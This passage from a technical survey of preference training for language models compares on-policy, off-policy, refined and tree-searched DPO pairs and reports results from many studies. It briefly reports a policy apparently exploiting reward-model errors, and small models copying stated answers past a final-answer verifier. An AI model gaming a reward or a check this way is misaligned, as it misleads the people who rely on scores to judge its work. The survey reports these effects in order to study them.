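| Policy | Qwen | 28.3 | 44.5 | +0.002 | −0.313 |
| Dataset | Qwen | 26.8 | 46.6 | +0.057 | −0.078 |

Fully on-policy pairs gave the best result for both models. Refinement pairs usually combine an off-policy preferred response with an on-policy rejected one, and training on pairs of this kind left both models' performance roughly unchanged.

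Likelihood displacement doesn't explain this. The preferred responses lost probability only in the fully on-policy case, which did best, and the same was true of the 13-billion-parameter model. When dataset solutions were preferred over the policy's own answers, the larger model's preferred responses gained more probability than in any other case. The gradient condition predicts this, because an improbable response tends to have a large gradient, which makes it hard for a probable rejected response to lower its probability. Yan and colleagues attribute the on-policy advantage to the slower decline in the rejected responses' probability. That explanation fits the best-performing case but not the others, since the larger model scored lowest in the case with the second-smallest decline.

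With dataset solutions as the preferred responses, the larger model scored 29.2 percent on problems like those in training, above the original model's 25.7 and close to the fully on-policy version's 29.9. On a different math test, its score fell from 79.5 to 72.2 percent. It seems to have learned something from the solutions that didn't carry over, which may explain what went wrong. However, the smaller model showed the reverse pattern, and its "on-policy" responses came from the larger model.

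It is also uncertain how far the result applies to refinement. The larger model gave the tokens of its own answers a typical probability of 0.70, compared with 0.24 for those of the dataset solutions. A revision that the policy writes with its own draft in context would probably be much closer to its usual style. The experiment is therefore good evidence against using someone else's solutions as the preferred responses, but weaker evidence against using the policy's own revisions.

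### Probability that leaves the dataset

Displacement can move probability to unseen responses, but the DPO loss allows probability to end up there even when training has fitted every pair. *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) gives a counterexample, much like the one by Song and colleagues, in which a policy minimizes the DPO loss while putting 90 percent of its probability on a response outside the data.

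Xu and colleagues also tested this on a small network with eight prompts and eight responses. The correct response to each prompt was known, and the preference data covered only some of the prompt-response pairs. DPO raised the probability of one response outside the data from 0.11 to 0.23. A reward model trained on the same data also overrated some unseen responses, but PPO's KL penalty on the policy's own samples kept those responses rare.

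In *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026) explain why DPO lacks this protection. They prove that the DPO loss also fits a different objective, in which the KL penalty covers only the responses in the dataset. If some unseen response has at least as high a reward as the ones in the data, the optimum of that objective gives every response in the data at most 1/e (about 37 percent) of its reference probability.

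In the running example with β = 1, suppose the data compare only D and A. The intended optimum gives A, B and C probabilities of 40, 39 and 21 percent, with D at one in 87,000. The other objective gives C 96.5 percent, A 3.5 percent and B zero, and leaves D at one in a million. Both policies have m = 3 and therefore the same loss. As with the other counterexamples, the equal loss doesn't determine which policy training will reach.

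The drift can persist throughout training. Pipano and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on preferences between summaries for four epochs. Of the preferred responses that lost probability in the first epoch, 99.63 percent kept losing it in each of the next three. The trained model beat the original in 51.8 percent of comparisons after one epoch, 45.0 percent after two and 34.7 percent after four. *ACPO* (2026) reports a similar pattern in models that handle images, where the preferred response's implicit reward rose briefly under DPO and then declined. Xu and colleagues saw a more extreme failure in competitive programming. Their 34-billion-parameter model initially solved 15.2 percent of the test problems. After one epoch of DPO on correct and incorrect programs from a dataset, it solved none and produced many meaningless snippets. They didn't track probabilities in that run, so displacement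 is only a likely cause.

### Anchoring the preferred response

The most direct fix adds a likelihood term, −γ log π(y⁺), to the loss. This term keeps pushing up the probability of the preferred response after the model has separated the pair, when the DPO gradient fades. In the refusal experiment, such a term prevented the drop in refusal rates.

The likelihood term's weight, γ, needs to be chosen carefully. At β = 0.1, DPO begins by pushing the preferred response with a strength of 0.05, so a likelihood term with γ = 1 would push 20 times as hard unless it is divided by the response's length. Without that division, training would mostly imitate the search. If D were preferred in every pair, the likelihood term alone would be lowest when D had all of the probability, whatever its reward. The term also doesn't prevent squeezing at the prefixes of the rejected response, and it can cause drift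 of its own. In *RAISED*, Dhouib, Elliker and colleagues (2026) trained a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model to resist malicious instructions and measured how much its output changed on 500 unrelated questions. By KL divergence, supervised fine-tuning changed the output 44 to 55 times as much as self-distillation did, while DPO changed it about 30 times as much.

DPO-Positive, which Pal and colleagues proposed in 2024, adds a penalty to the DPO loss to counter the fall in preferred responses' probability. Pipano and colleagues object that such penalties are ad hoc and need an extra coefficient. A more important limit for search data is that a penalty that merely kept D at its reference probability would leave it at one in a million. ACPO has the same limit because it holds the preferred response's implicit reward fairly steady while the rejected one's falls.

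Yan and colleagues' Flex-DPO uses a smaller β for the rejected response's log-ratio than for the preferred response's. This slows the decline in the rejected response's probability, but the gains in math were at most about one percentage point. On a poetry task, quality peaked when β was 0.08 for the rejected response and 0.1 for the preferred one. Unequal values also break the derivation of DPO, because the Z(x) terms no longer cancel.

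Pipano and colleagues' SquaredPO replaces each log-ratio log t with (log t)/t, where t is the response's probability divided by its reference probability. When a preferred response becomes less likely, the loss pushes its probability back up more strongly. After four epochs, the trained model still beat the original 51.0 percent of the time, compared with 48.3 percent for χPO and 34.7 percent for DPO. After one epoch, DPO was slightly ahead. But (log t)/t reaches its maximum at t = e, so raising a preferred response's probability beyond about 2.7 times its reference probability no longer reduces the loss. That limit is sensible for common responses, but it would keep D's probability at or below about three in a million, which removes the benefit of having found it.

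### Filtering pairs and fine-tuning first

Filtering removes the pairs most likely to cause displacement. In the refusal experiment, training on the 5 percent of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores raised refusal rates more than adding a likelihood term did. Keeping up to 15 percent worked about as well, but keeping more lowered the refusal rate. When each pair requires a search, discarding at least 85 percent of them wastes most of the compute spent on search, and the right cutoff for refinement data is unknown. The remaining pairs can still have other problems, since the score does not measure whether the policy could have written the preferred response.

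Filtering can also remove useful comparisons. Xu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on pairs labeled for both safety and helpfulness. Dropping pairs in which both responses were unsafe raised the share of safe answers from 71.8 to 80.8 percent and made the answers more helpful. Dropping pairs in which both were safe raised the safe share to 95.8 percent, but helpfulness fell sharply because the model had learned from those pairs which safe answer was better.

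Supervised fine-tuning before DPO deals with improbability more directly. In the same experiments, fine-tuning on safe responses from the preference dataset before DPO raised the final share of safe answers from 55.4 to 71.8 percent. In the running example, if fine-tuning raised D to 10 percent and shrank the others in proportion, DPO would start with a response that the policy actually gives. But the fine-tuned model also becomes the reference, which changes the optimum. At β = 1, D's share at the optimum would rise from one in 87,000 to 56 percent, even though its reward stayed the same. The developer in effect assumes before DPO that the searched responses are good, so the quality of the search matters more.

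Fine-tuning only on preferred responses also leaves an off-policy rejected response improbable, and Ren and Sutherland found that longer fine-tuning before DPO worsened the decline during it. They instead fine-tuned on both responses in each pair. Before DPO, this made the model slightly worse than one fine-tuned on preferred responses alone, winning 47 percent of comparisons. After four epochs of DPO, it won 69 percent with ChatGPT as the judge and 60 percent with Claude. Fine-tuning on both responses should matter less when the rejected response is the policy's own draft, because that response is already likely under the policy.

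## Controlled experiments that change where the pairs come from

Measuring how much these effects matter in practice requires experiments that change the source of the responses but keep the prompts and the loss the same. Two papers from 2024 made the case for on-policy data. *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) compared offline and online training with the same loss, IPO. The offline runs used a fixed set of pairs, while the online runs sampled new pairs from the current policy and labeled them with a preference model trained on that same fixed set, so they used no additional human judgments. On four datasets, covering summaries, chat, helpfulness and harmlessness, online training reached a higher peak win rate and generally did better at any given KL divergence from the starting model. Tang and colleagues searched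 over settings for the offline runs but used a single configuration for the online runs, so tuning is unlikely to explain the difference.

Neither broader coverage nor better offline responses explained the gap, which persisted with larger policies and with a non-contrastive loss. Offline training improved when its responses came from a distribution close to the starting policy. Policies trained offline were also better at picking the preferred response in a pair but worse at writing one. This fits the earlier counterexamples, in which a policy fits every comparison and still puts much of its probability on responses outside the pairs.

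Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, found that on-policy sampling helped most when the high-reward responses were unlikely under the reference policy. When those responses were already likely, supervised training on offline data could be enough. Their experiments ranged from small bandit problems to full-scale language models. In their account, each update moves the policy part of the way toward the high-reward region, and the next samples start from there. The policy therefore doesn't have to find a high-reward response in its initial samples, which would take about a million samples for D in the running example. But this requires intermediate responses, each somewhat better than the last and within reach of the current policy. A refiner is most useful where those intermediate responses don't exist.

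### Static and on-policy pairs over two rounds

Later experiments gave more mixed results. In *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) trained three models with DPO for two rounds and tried every order of static and on-policy pairs. The static responses were written by other models and came from UltraFeedback, while the model in training wrote the on-policy responses. The same preference model labeled both kinds. The table gives each model's length-corrected win rate against reference answers on AlpacaEval 2.

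| Round 1 | Round 2 | Llama-3 8B | Zephyr 7B | Phi-2 2.7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 24.6 | 8.1 | 5.8 |
| Static | None | 27.7 | 20.8 | 6.0 |
| On-policy | None | 34.0 | 13.7 | 4.2 |
| Static | Static | 27.8 | 23.8 | 6.4 |
| Static | On-policy | 40.6 | 33.3 | 4.9 |
| On-policy | Static | 36.4 | 22.2 | 5.7 |
| On-policy | On-policy | 44.5 | 19.2 | 5.6 |

For Llama-3, which had already had extensive instruction training, on-policy pairs were better at every point. Zephyr, which had only had supervised fine-tuning, did better with static pairs in the first round. After that round, on-policy pairs were much better, and a static round followed by an on-policy round beat two on-policy rounds by 14 points. For Phi-2, static pairs were ahead throughout, but the differences are small. AlpacaEval has 805 prompts, so a score near 5 percent has a sampling error of up to about 0.8 points.

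Sun and colleagues explain the pattern with two stages. In the first, "preference injection", the policy's own responses are too poor to show what the judge rewards, so it needs diverse responses from other sources. In the second, "preference fine-tuning", it gains more from high-quality responses, which it can now produce itself. To find out which stage a policy is in, they use a preference model to compare two of its responses with two static ones for each prompt. If the policy's responses win more than half of the comparisons, Sun and colleagues recommend on-policy pairs.

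Llama-3's responses won 62 to 69 percent of these comparisons and Phi-2's won 23 to 25 percent. Zephyr's share rose from 40 to 66 percent after a static round. The rule gave the better source in eight of the table's nine comparisons. It also worked for Qwen2.5-1.5B and Pythia-6.9B, which both did better with static pairs, although Pythia never scored above 3 percent.

The rule measures which source gives better answers, not how far either source is from the policy. A stage therefore depends on the dataset as well as the policy, and Sun and colleagues note that one model can be in both stages at once, relative to two different static datasets. The rule's one failure is consistent with this reading. After an on-policy round, Zephyr's responses won 58 percent of comparisons, but static pairs then added 8.5 points and on-policy pairs 5.5. With a correction for length, Zephyr's responses won 46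 percent, so they were probably the worse set.

However, quality can't be the whole explanation. Sun and colleagues also trained Zephyr on a third set of pairs, written by Llama-3. These responses were off-policy, better on average than the static ones, and less varied. In the first round, training on them gave a score of 13.5 percent, compared with 13.7 percent for Zephyr's own responses and 20.8 percent for the static pairs. Switching from Zephyr's responses to Llama-3's therefore made almost no difference, which is evidence against origin as the main cause in that round. Sun and colleagues attribute the static pairs' higher score to the variety of their responses. But those responses came from models of very different strength, so the static pairs may also have had larger quality gaps.

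After a static round, training on the Llama-3 pairs raised Zephyr's length-corrected score to 29.3 percent, while training on Zephyr's own pairs raised it to 33.3 percent. Llama-3 was still the stronger model at that point, so the four-point difference may come from using on-policy data. Without the length correction, however, both scores were about 37 percent.

The best order can also depend on the loss. Llama-3 fell to 12.7 percent after a static round followed by an on-policy round with SLiC-HF, another preference loss, compared with 40.6 percent after the same sequence with DPO. With two on-policy rounds of SLiC-HF, it reached 39.5 percent.

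A larger sweep in *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* provides evidence that relative quality matters. It trained 225 models with each of four methods, including DPO. One dataset, Magpie-Air, had responses from a model stronger than the models being trained, and most methods did best when trained directly on them. The other, UltraFeedback, had weaker responses, and most methods did best when these were replaced with the starting model's own.

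The better source of responses also depended on β, the strength of the penalty for moving away from the reference. When the paper's own method trained a Llama model on Magpie-Air prompts, self-generated responses gave better results at β = 0.1, but the stronger model's responses gave the best result overall at β = 0.003. This may be because learning from unfamiliar responses requires a larger move away from the reference. An experiment that uses only one value of β can therefore favor either source, depending on the value.

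### Quality or origin

*What Matters in Data for DPO?* reports the most systematic evidence for the role of response quality. The experiments started with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that had undergone only supervised fine-tuning. For each of about 42,000 UltraFeedback prompts, they used five responses of different quality, as scored by a reward model. Each experiment varied either the chosen or the rejected response while holding the other fixed. Before preference training, the model scored 12.7 percent on AlpacaEval 2.

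| Quality of the varied response | Varied side preferred, rejected fixed at worst | Varied side rejected, preferred fixed at best |
|---|---|---|
| Best | 36.5 | – |
| High | 30.9 | 33.6 |
| Medium | 26.7 | 34.2 |
| Low | 25.8 | 34.5 |
| Worst | – | 36.5 |

Changing the preferred response moved the score by almost 11 points, and changing the rejected one moved it by about 3. A further test separated the effect of the preferred responses' quality from that of the reward gap between preferred and rejected responses. Narrowing the average gap from 3.54 to 1.92 while keeping the same preferred responses lowered the score only from 33.0 to 31.6 percent. Using poorer preferred responses while keeping the gap at about 3.5 lowered it from 33.0 to 24.3 percent. These figures are averages over three runs, and a smaller dataset showed the same general pattern.

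The paper also analyzes pairs in which the preferred response comes from a fixed, better source and the rejected one is a fresh sample from the policy, much like the pairs that Xie and colleagues' argument favors. When β is small, the factor σ(−βm) in the DPO gradient stays near one half, so the average update is approximately

(β/2) · [ average of ∇log π(y⁺) − average of ∇log π(y⁻) ]

The second average is zero because the policy's probabilities always sum to one, so raising the probability of some responses must lower that of others by the same total amount. This leaves supervised fine-tuning on the preferred responses, plus a smaller term that acts as a KL penalty. Experimental results on UltraFeedback were consistent with this. This form of DPO reached 37.6 percent, and fine-tuning on the preferred responses alone reached 35.8 percent.

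In refinement, therefore, if the rejected responses are ordinary, unselected drafts, DPO comes close to imitating the refiner and has many of imitation's weaknesses. SPAR rejects only drafts that failed, and their average gradient isn't zero, so its pairs still teach the policy what to avoid.

In *CROCO*, Zhang, Basirat and Elliott (2026) conclude instead that EuroLLM-9B, a multilingual model, gained more from its own responses than from another model's because its own responses were on-policy, not because of data quality. They trained it on pairs chosen from 64 of its own responses to each prompt, then repeated the process with responses from aya-3B, a smaller model. Training on its own responses improved its score on a set of language tests in 10 of 14 settings. With aya-3B's responses, the gains were smaller and often absent.

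The experiment can't support that conclusion. Its only off-policy source was aya-3B, which is a third of EuroLLM's size and scored lower in all seven languages, so the responses differed in origin and probably in quality. The sampling temperature also differed, at 0.1 for aya-3B and 0.7 for EuroLLM. If the off-policy test reused those aya-3B responses, as it appears to have done, its pairs probably had less contrast too. The gap was also small. When training covered all seven languages together, the average gain was 0.4 points with EuroLLM's own responses and 0.2 points with aya-3B's.

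Supervised fine-tuning on the best of EuroLLM's own responses left the average score unchanged, while fine-tuning on the best of aya-3B's lowered it by 6.8 points. DPO on pairs from aya-3B, the weaker model, avoided this drop. This fits the reasoning behind the Olmo 3 data that the difference between two responses can be useful even when neither is worth imitating.

*What Matters in Data for DPO?* doesn't separate the effect of response quality from the effect of origin either. Its five responses came from several models, so responses in different quality tiers were often from different models, and a better response may also have been more or less likely under the policy.

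One of its smaller experiments, however, gives better evidence that origin matters than anything in *CROCO*. It mixed on-policy rejected responses into the data while keeping the average quality of the preferred responses the same. With 10 percent on-policy data, the AlpacaEval score rose from 34.5 to 39.4 percent. No choice of rejected response in the table above came within two points of that, so the quality of the rejected responses probably doesn't explain the gain. A share of 20 percent added nothing more, and accuracy on a test of truthfulness fell by about 2 points. With poor preferred responses, the same change raised the AlpacaEval score only from 25.8 to 27.7. On-policy rejected responses seem to help, but they don't make up for weak preferred ones.

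The evidence is less clear on whether the samples also have to be fresh. In a trial on Danish tasks, Zhang and colleagues found that training on fixed pairs from the starting policy raised scores by about 0.6 points, while online DPO stayed within 0.2 points of the original model. This conflicts with the result of Tang and colleagues, but the trial covered one language and sampled only 16 responses per prompt. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the policy learned to exploit errors in the reward model.

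### Best-of-N with up to 200 samples

Even when pairs come from the policy itself, taking more samples does not reliably improve them. *Finding the Sweet Spot* (Xiao, Ye and colleagues, 2025) increased the number of responses per prompt from 5 to 200 and paired the highest-scoring response with the lowest-scoring one, using the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B. The trained models' scores fluctuated or fell as the number of samples grew. The instruction-tuned Llama got steadily worse, and the instruction-tuned Mistral improved slightly before it declined.

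One possible reason is that the preferred responses have moved too far from the policy. In the theory of best-of-N, the bound on the KL divergence between the winner's distribution and the policy rises from 0.81 for 5 samples to 4.30 for 200. A second experiment makes this explanation unlikely. Xiao and colleagues picked seven responses to each prompt: the best, the worst, and those closest to the mean reward and to one and two standard deviations above and below it. They trained a separate model on each of the 21 possible pairs. The table shows the AlpacaEval scores when the preferred response was always the best of 200.

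| Rejected response | Llama base | Llama instruct | Mistral base | Mistral instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst of 200 | 16.8 | 43.1 | 15.9 | 33.5 |
| Two deviations below the mean | 19.1 | 48.1 | 19.6 | 34.2 |
| One deviation below the mean | 18.6 | 47.8 | 17.3 | 31.7 |
| Mean | 17.8 | 47.7 | 17.3 | 28.9 |
| Two deviations above the mean | 10.6 | 25.9 | 8.0 | 19.8 |

The preferred responses are identical within each column, so the problem was in the rejected responses. Pairing the best response with the worst gave the lowest training loss but not the best model, which Xiao and colleagues take as a sign of overfitting. Responses with very low rewards may be strange or broken, and the model can learn to tell these from good ones without learning much about quality. For three of the four models, an average response worked better as the rejected one than the worst response did. A rejected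 response almost as good as the preferred one worked far worse than either, probably because the two were too similar.

Xiao and colleagues choose the preferred response from all the samples and use the lowest-scoring of just five as the rejected one. With this rule, performance improved as the number of samples grew. The policy generated every response in these experiments, so differences of several points came only from how the pairs were selected.

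### Revisions by a stronger model

A refiner changes the author of the text as well as its distribution. D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* using CLAIR. The policy, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, answered 32,000 prompts, and GPT-4-turbo made minimal revisions to its answers. In one example, the policy wrote that two of five listed restaurants are in Paris. GPT-4-turbo corrected the number to three but also added a remark about the city's reputation for food, so not every change fixes an error.

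Three other datasets used the same prompts. One paired two responses from the policy, and GPT-4-turbo picked the preferred one. Another paired the policy's response with an answer that GPT-4-turbo wrote from scratch. The third paired existing responses from other models, and in about 80 percent of its pairs the preferred response came from a model weaker than the policy.

The paper also introduces the Anchored Preference Optimization (APO) losses, which specify what should happen to each response's probability and not only to the difference. Write r⁺ and r⁻ for β times the log-ratios of the preferred and rejected responses. Then

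APO-zero loss = −σ(r⁺) + σ(r⁻)

APO-down loss = σ(r⁺) − σ(r⁺ − r⁻)

APO-zero raises the likelihood of the preferred response and lowers that of the rejected one. It suits data in which the preferred responses are better than those the policy generates. APO-down lowers the likelihood of both, the rejected one more, and is meant for a policy that is already better than its data. At the start of training, APO-zero and DPO update the policy in the same direction, but APO-zero continues until the preferred response itself has become more likely.

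The table gives the change in accuracy on MixEval-Hard, a set of difficult questions with known answers. Each run saved 18 checkpoints, and each cell shows the change for the best checkpoint, followed by the average across all 18.

| Preferred response | Rejected response | DPO | APO-zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo's revision | Policy | 0.55 / −1.68 | 7.65 / 2.93 |
| GPT-4-turbo's own answer | Policy | −5.00 / −6.94 | −1.70 / −2.72 |
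| Policy | Policy | 4.00 / 0.56 | 4.65 / 0.02 |
| Other models | Other models | 1.10 / −0.74 | 0.80 / −1.99 |

In the first two rows, the same strong model wrote the preferred responses and the same policy wrote the rejected ones, but revisions were far better training data than new answers. The new answers were good enough that supervised fine-tuning on them raised accuracy by up to 2.45 points. Their failure in preference training resembles the result in *3D-Properties*, where training the policy to prefer someone else's solutions to its own answers brought little or no gain.

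D'Oosterlinck and colleagues attribute the advantage of revisions to contrast, because a revision has fewer irrelevant differences from its draft. But a revision is probably also more likely under the policy than a new answer, and the experiment doesn't separate these two explanations. The revisions also weren't especially minimal, sharing 43 percent of their distinct tokens with the drafts, compared with 39 percent for two independent answers from the policy and 24 percent for GPT-4-turbo's new answers.

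Whether revisions beat on-policy pairs, and by how much, depends on the loss and the test. With DPO, revisions did worse than on-policy pairs on these questions and about equally well on a later set, where the best gains were 5.05 and 5.20 points, respectively. With APO-zero, revisions did better on both sets, but only by 5.95 points to 5.35 on the later one. When each used its best loss, on-policy pairs gave the larger gain on AlpacaEval, 7.6 points against 5.1. A developer who trains on refined responses with plain DPO therefore can't count on a benefit from the stronger reviser.

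### Revisions by the model itself

Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ReDraft, Don't Just Distill*, removed the difference in authorship by having the model write the responses it trains on. ReDraft keeps a model's response to a problem if it is correct, and otherwise asks the same model to revise it with an expert's response in view. A verifier discards revisions that are still wrong. The model learns to produce the accepted responses from the prompt alone. This is supervised fine-tuning, with no rejected responses in the training data, so applying the results to DPO is an inference. The comparison is still useful because GPT-5.5 supplied the expert responses for both ReDraft and the baseline, which trained on them directly.

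Two vision-language models, with 3 and 7 billion parameters, learned to count objects, read clocks and reassemble shuffled images. The table shows the average gain on the new task and the average drop on eight tests of earlier abilities. OPSD is self-distillation with a teacher that is given a verified solution.

| Training | Gain on new task | Loss on earlier abilities |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on expert responses | 52.9 | 16.6 |
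| OPSD | 19.3 | 6.2 |
| ReDraft | 56.9 | 1.5 |

ReDraft caused about a tenth as much forgetting as expert responses, but revision may not explain all of the difference. On the clock and image tasks, which the models could hardly do at first, the losses were 2.2 points with ReDraft and 7.8 with expert responses. The overall averages imply that the loss on the counting task was about 34 points with expert responses and almost zero with ReDraft. The models could already answer about half of the counting problems, so many of ReDraft's targets there were the model's own correct answers, unrevised.

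Zhang and colleagues measured each response's distance from the policy by computing its perplexity under the original model. Perplexity is the inverse of the typical probability per token, so lower values mean the model assigns the response's tokens higher probability.

| Response | 3B model | 7B model |
|---|---|---|
| Model's own incorrect attempt | 1.30 | 1.30 |
| Model's verified revision | 1.62 | 1.47 |
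| Expert response | 5.33 | 5.90 |

For the 3-billion-parameter model, these values correspond to typical token probabilities of 0.77 for the model's own attempts, 0.62 for the revisions and 0.19 for the expert responses. The revisions are therefore much closer to the model's own writing than the expert responses are. But at these probabilities, a 200-token revision would still be about 10¹⁹ times less likely than an attempt of the same length. A response can thus be familiar enough to learn from safely and still be much too improbable for an exact importance weight.

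A variant tests more directly whether distance from the smaller model's own text matters. GPT-5.5 edited the model's failed attempts instead of writing whole responses, so the same expert provided the knowledge in both cases. On the clock and image tasks, the edited responses had a median perplexity of 3.29, compared with 8.16 for responses the expert wrote itself. Training on the edited responses gave higher accuracy on the new tasks, at 85.8 versus 76.4 percent for clocks and 79.3 versus 72.5 percent for images. The average score on earlier abilities was also higher, but only by 0.7 and 2.1 points respectively. Keeping responses close to the model's own text seems to have helped the model learn the new skill more than it prevented forgetting.

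Small models may be copying the correct answer instead of revising their reasoning. In the main experiments, the instruction stated the answer, so a model could copy it and adjust the text around it. A verifier that checks only the final answer accepts such a response even if the reasoning is still wrong. When Zhang and colleagues gave only the expert's response, without stating the answer separately, the 3-billion-parameter model repaired 0.6 percent of its failed clock readings and 2.5 percent of its failed image problems. The 7-billion-parameter model repaired 17 and 19 percent, and a 32-billion-parameter model repaired over 96 percent of both.

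### Varying distance at similar quality

Few of these experiments change how far the responses are from the policy while holding their quality fixed. Among the DPO experiments, *InCo-DPO* comes closest because it measures both distance and quality. Good openings tend to lead to good answers, so a stronger model, Qwen2.5-72B, writes the first two to eight tokens and the policy writes the rest. In one example, the policy refuses to answer a prompt that asks about a specific event, but when given the opening "A few years ago", it describes one. *InCo-DPO* also tests having the policy rewrite a complete Qwen answer in its own words.

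For each source, a reward model chose the best and worst of five responses. The table shows the results for Gemma-2-9B. The consistency weight is based on WPO's measure of how likely a response is under the policy. The last two columns give AlpacaEval scores after training with DPO and with WPO.

| Source of responses | Average reward | Consistency weight | DPO | WPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 0.151 | 0.54 | 65.8 | – |
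| Policy, rewriting Qwen's answer | 0.151 | 0.68 | 68.4 | 75.7 |
| Policy, continuing Qwen's opening | 0.150 | 0.90 | 71.9 | 73.1 |
| Policy alone | 0.147 | 0.91 | 68.4 | – |

In the first three rows, the average reward is nearly constant while the responses become more typical of the policy, and the DPO score rises by 6 points. In the last two rows, consistency is nearly constant, and the score rises by 3.5 points with higher reward. Both quality and distance from the policy therefore seem to matter. WPO, which gives less weight to unlikely responses, helped rewriting much more than continuation, as one would expect if mismatch had been holding rewriting back.

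These comparisons have some weaknesses. The paper searched for the best learning rate and opening length for continuation but used another paper's recommended settings for the policy's own responses. The average rewards span only 0.004 across the table, so a difference of 0.001 isn't negligible. The results also vary by model. Continuation with DPO improved Llama-3 as well, from 48.1 to 50.6 percent, but WPO on the same kind of data gave only 37.4 percent. For a version of Mistral-7B with little post-training, Qwen's responses worked better than the policy's own, much as static pairs did for Zephyr.

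Another test in the same paper shows how hard it is to change only one property. Raising the continuation temperature from 0.5 to 0.8 left the average reward at 0.150 and lowered the consistency weight from 0.91 to 0.86. As the temperature rose, AlpacaEval scores were 70.9, 71.9, 72.4 and 70.6 percent, with no clear trend. But the reward gap within pairs also grew by about a tenth, which may have offset any harm from lower consistency.

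A stricter experiment would match pairs on the rewards of both responses and vary only the responses' probability under the policy. Xiao and colleagues' pools of 200 samples would allow this for responses that the policy normally produces. The method fails for the discoveries that make search most valuable. In the running example, testing D fairly would require an equally good response that is common under the policy, and if the policy had one, there would be little reason to search for D.

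## Results from systems that train on tree search and refinement

Most systems that train on search output become more accurate, but a higher score alone doesn't show why. The search may have found better responses or labeled them more accurately, or repeating the search each round may have kept the data closer to the current policy. Published comparisons usually change at least two of these factors at once.

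### Tree search with new data each round

Xie and colleagues applied their method to Mistral-7B after fine-tuning it on about 540,000 math and coding problems. Their search scores each partial or complete solution by adding two numbers. The first is 1 if the final answer is correct, −1 if it is wrong and 0 if the solution is unfinished. The second is the policy's own estimate of the probability that the solution is on the right track. A step's value Q is the change it makes to this score plus the average value of the steps explored after it.

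One of their search trees is for a chemistry question about how many oxygen molecules balance an equation. At the last step, the policy gave the preferred and rejected continuations nearly equal probabilities, 0.380 and 0.388. After the search, their Q values were 0.71 and −0.45, which makes the preference label clear. The policy often writes either continuation, so there is little mismatch within the step. The prefixes are less representative of what the policy writes, because the method collects pairs only along paths that lead to a correct answer.

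The visit counts that soften each label are coarse because the search runs only five iterations per step. If both steps get two visits, the loss gives both orderings equal weight and the pair teaches no preference, however far apart the Q values are. This smoothing already gives DPO a finite target, which may be why replacing DPO with IPO made little difference. IPO scored higher on three of seven datasets.

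The table gives accuracy in percent on three sets of science and commonsense questions and two sets of math problems. The version without tree search compares whole responses and uses a similar amount of computation.

| Training data | ARC-C | CommonsenseQA | SciQ | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 60.6 | 54.1 | 80.8 | 75.9 | 28.9 |
| Tree search, initial policy only | 70.8 | 68.5 | 87.4 | 79.9 | 31.9 |
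| Whole responses, new each round | 75.3 | 63.1 | 87.6 | 79.7 | 32.9 |
| Tree search, new each round | 76.4 | 74.8 | 88.5 | 80.7 | 32.2 |

Running new searches each round, instead of keeping the initial policy's searches, added 5.6 points on ARC-C and 6.3 on CommonsenseQA. But on these question sets the resampled version also used 47.8 percent of the training data, compared with 19.2 percent for the other version. The responses improved during training too, as search found a correct answer to 83.0 percent of ARC-C questions with the initial policy and 92.1 percent with the trained policy. The gain therefore combines fresher data, more prompts and better responses. On MATH, resampling added only 0.3 points, which could easily be chance. Xie and colleagues attribute the small gain to the initial policy's earlier training on similar problems.

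The effect of tree search also varied by benchmark. Compared with training on whole responses, which the policy also resampled each round, tree search raised scores by 11.7 points on CommonsenseQA, 1.1 on ARC-C and 1.0 on GSM8K, but lowered them by 0.7 on MATH. Any harm from the distorted frequencies in the tree was therefore usually smaller than the benefit of step-level labels and searched steps. The comparison can't measure that harm directly, because the whole-response pairs were also selected by score.

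Label quality had a clearer effect. Adding the reference solutions to the search raised the accuracy of the training signal from 81.2 to 97.9 percent, and MATH accuracy rose from 32.2 to 34.7 percent. Better labels may not explain all of this gain, since the reference steps were probably also better than the policy's own. The gain almost certainly didn't come from a smaller distribution mismatch, because the reference steps are less like what the policy usually writes.

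A separate test varied only whether the prompt included an example answer when the policy evaluated solutions. With the answer, the policy scored a correct MATH solution higher than an incorrect one about 77 percent of the time. Without it, the policy did so 48 percent of the time, no better than chance. Giving hidden context to a judge is less risky than giving it to the model that writes the responses, because the context changes the labels and steers the search, but the policy still writes each step without it.

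### Why accuracy rose and fell

With new data each round, validation accuracy on ARC-C repeatedly peaked and then dipped. Xie and colleagues attribute the dips to training too little on each round's pairs. Suppose a prompt has a good, a mediocre and a poor response. Training on the good and mediocre responses as a pair makes the mediocre one less likely. If the model still produces it fairly often, the next round may pair it with the poor response and make it more likely again, and the cycle can repeat. Xie and colleagues recommend several optimization passes over each round's data before sampling again.

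This explanation is plausible, but it comes from the proof of their convergence theorem, not from an experiment that varied the number of passes. The theorem also assumes that training fits every pair drawn so far, whereas the algorithm trains only on the new pairs in each round. Keeping the old pairs, as DAgger does, would leave the comparison between the good and mediocre responses in the data and counteract the cycle. Some stale data may therefore be useful. More passes can also do harm, because repeated training on the same pairs can keep lowering the probability of preferred responses, as Pipano and colleagues found.

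Another possible cause is that each round uses new prompts, and training on them may make the model forget what it learned from earlier ones. A third, from Chen and colleagues' theory, is that large on-policy updates can oscillate when the preferences are cyclic.

### Tree search over revisions

In *SPAR*, Cheng and colleagues search over revisions of complete answers. They first fine-tuned an actor and a refiner on data from GPT-4o-mini, but skipped this step for a 70-billion-parameter model that was already strong enough. Each of the three training rounds used 10,000 prompts and produced about 5,000 pairs. The refiner could try up to 15 revisions per failed answer. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the average number of revisions fell from 4.3 in the first round to 3.4 in the third.

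The actor was trained with DPO plus a small likelihood term on the accepted revision, which is one of the methods used to limit likelihood displacement. The refiner was trained on its own successful revisions and on the verdicts that matched its majority vote.

The table shows average scores on IFEval, a set of 541 prompts with requirements that a program can check, such as word count. The refiner's judgments therefore don't affect the scores.

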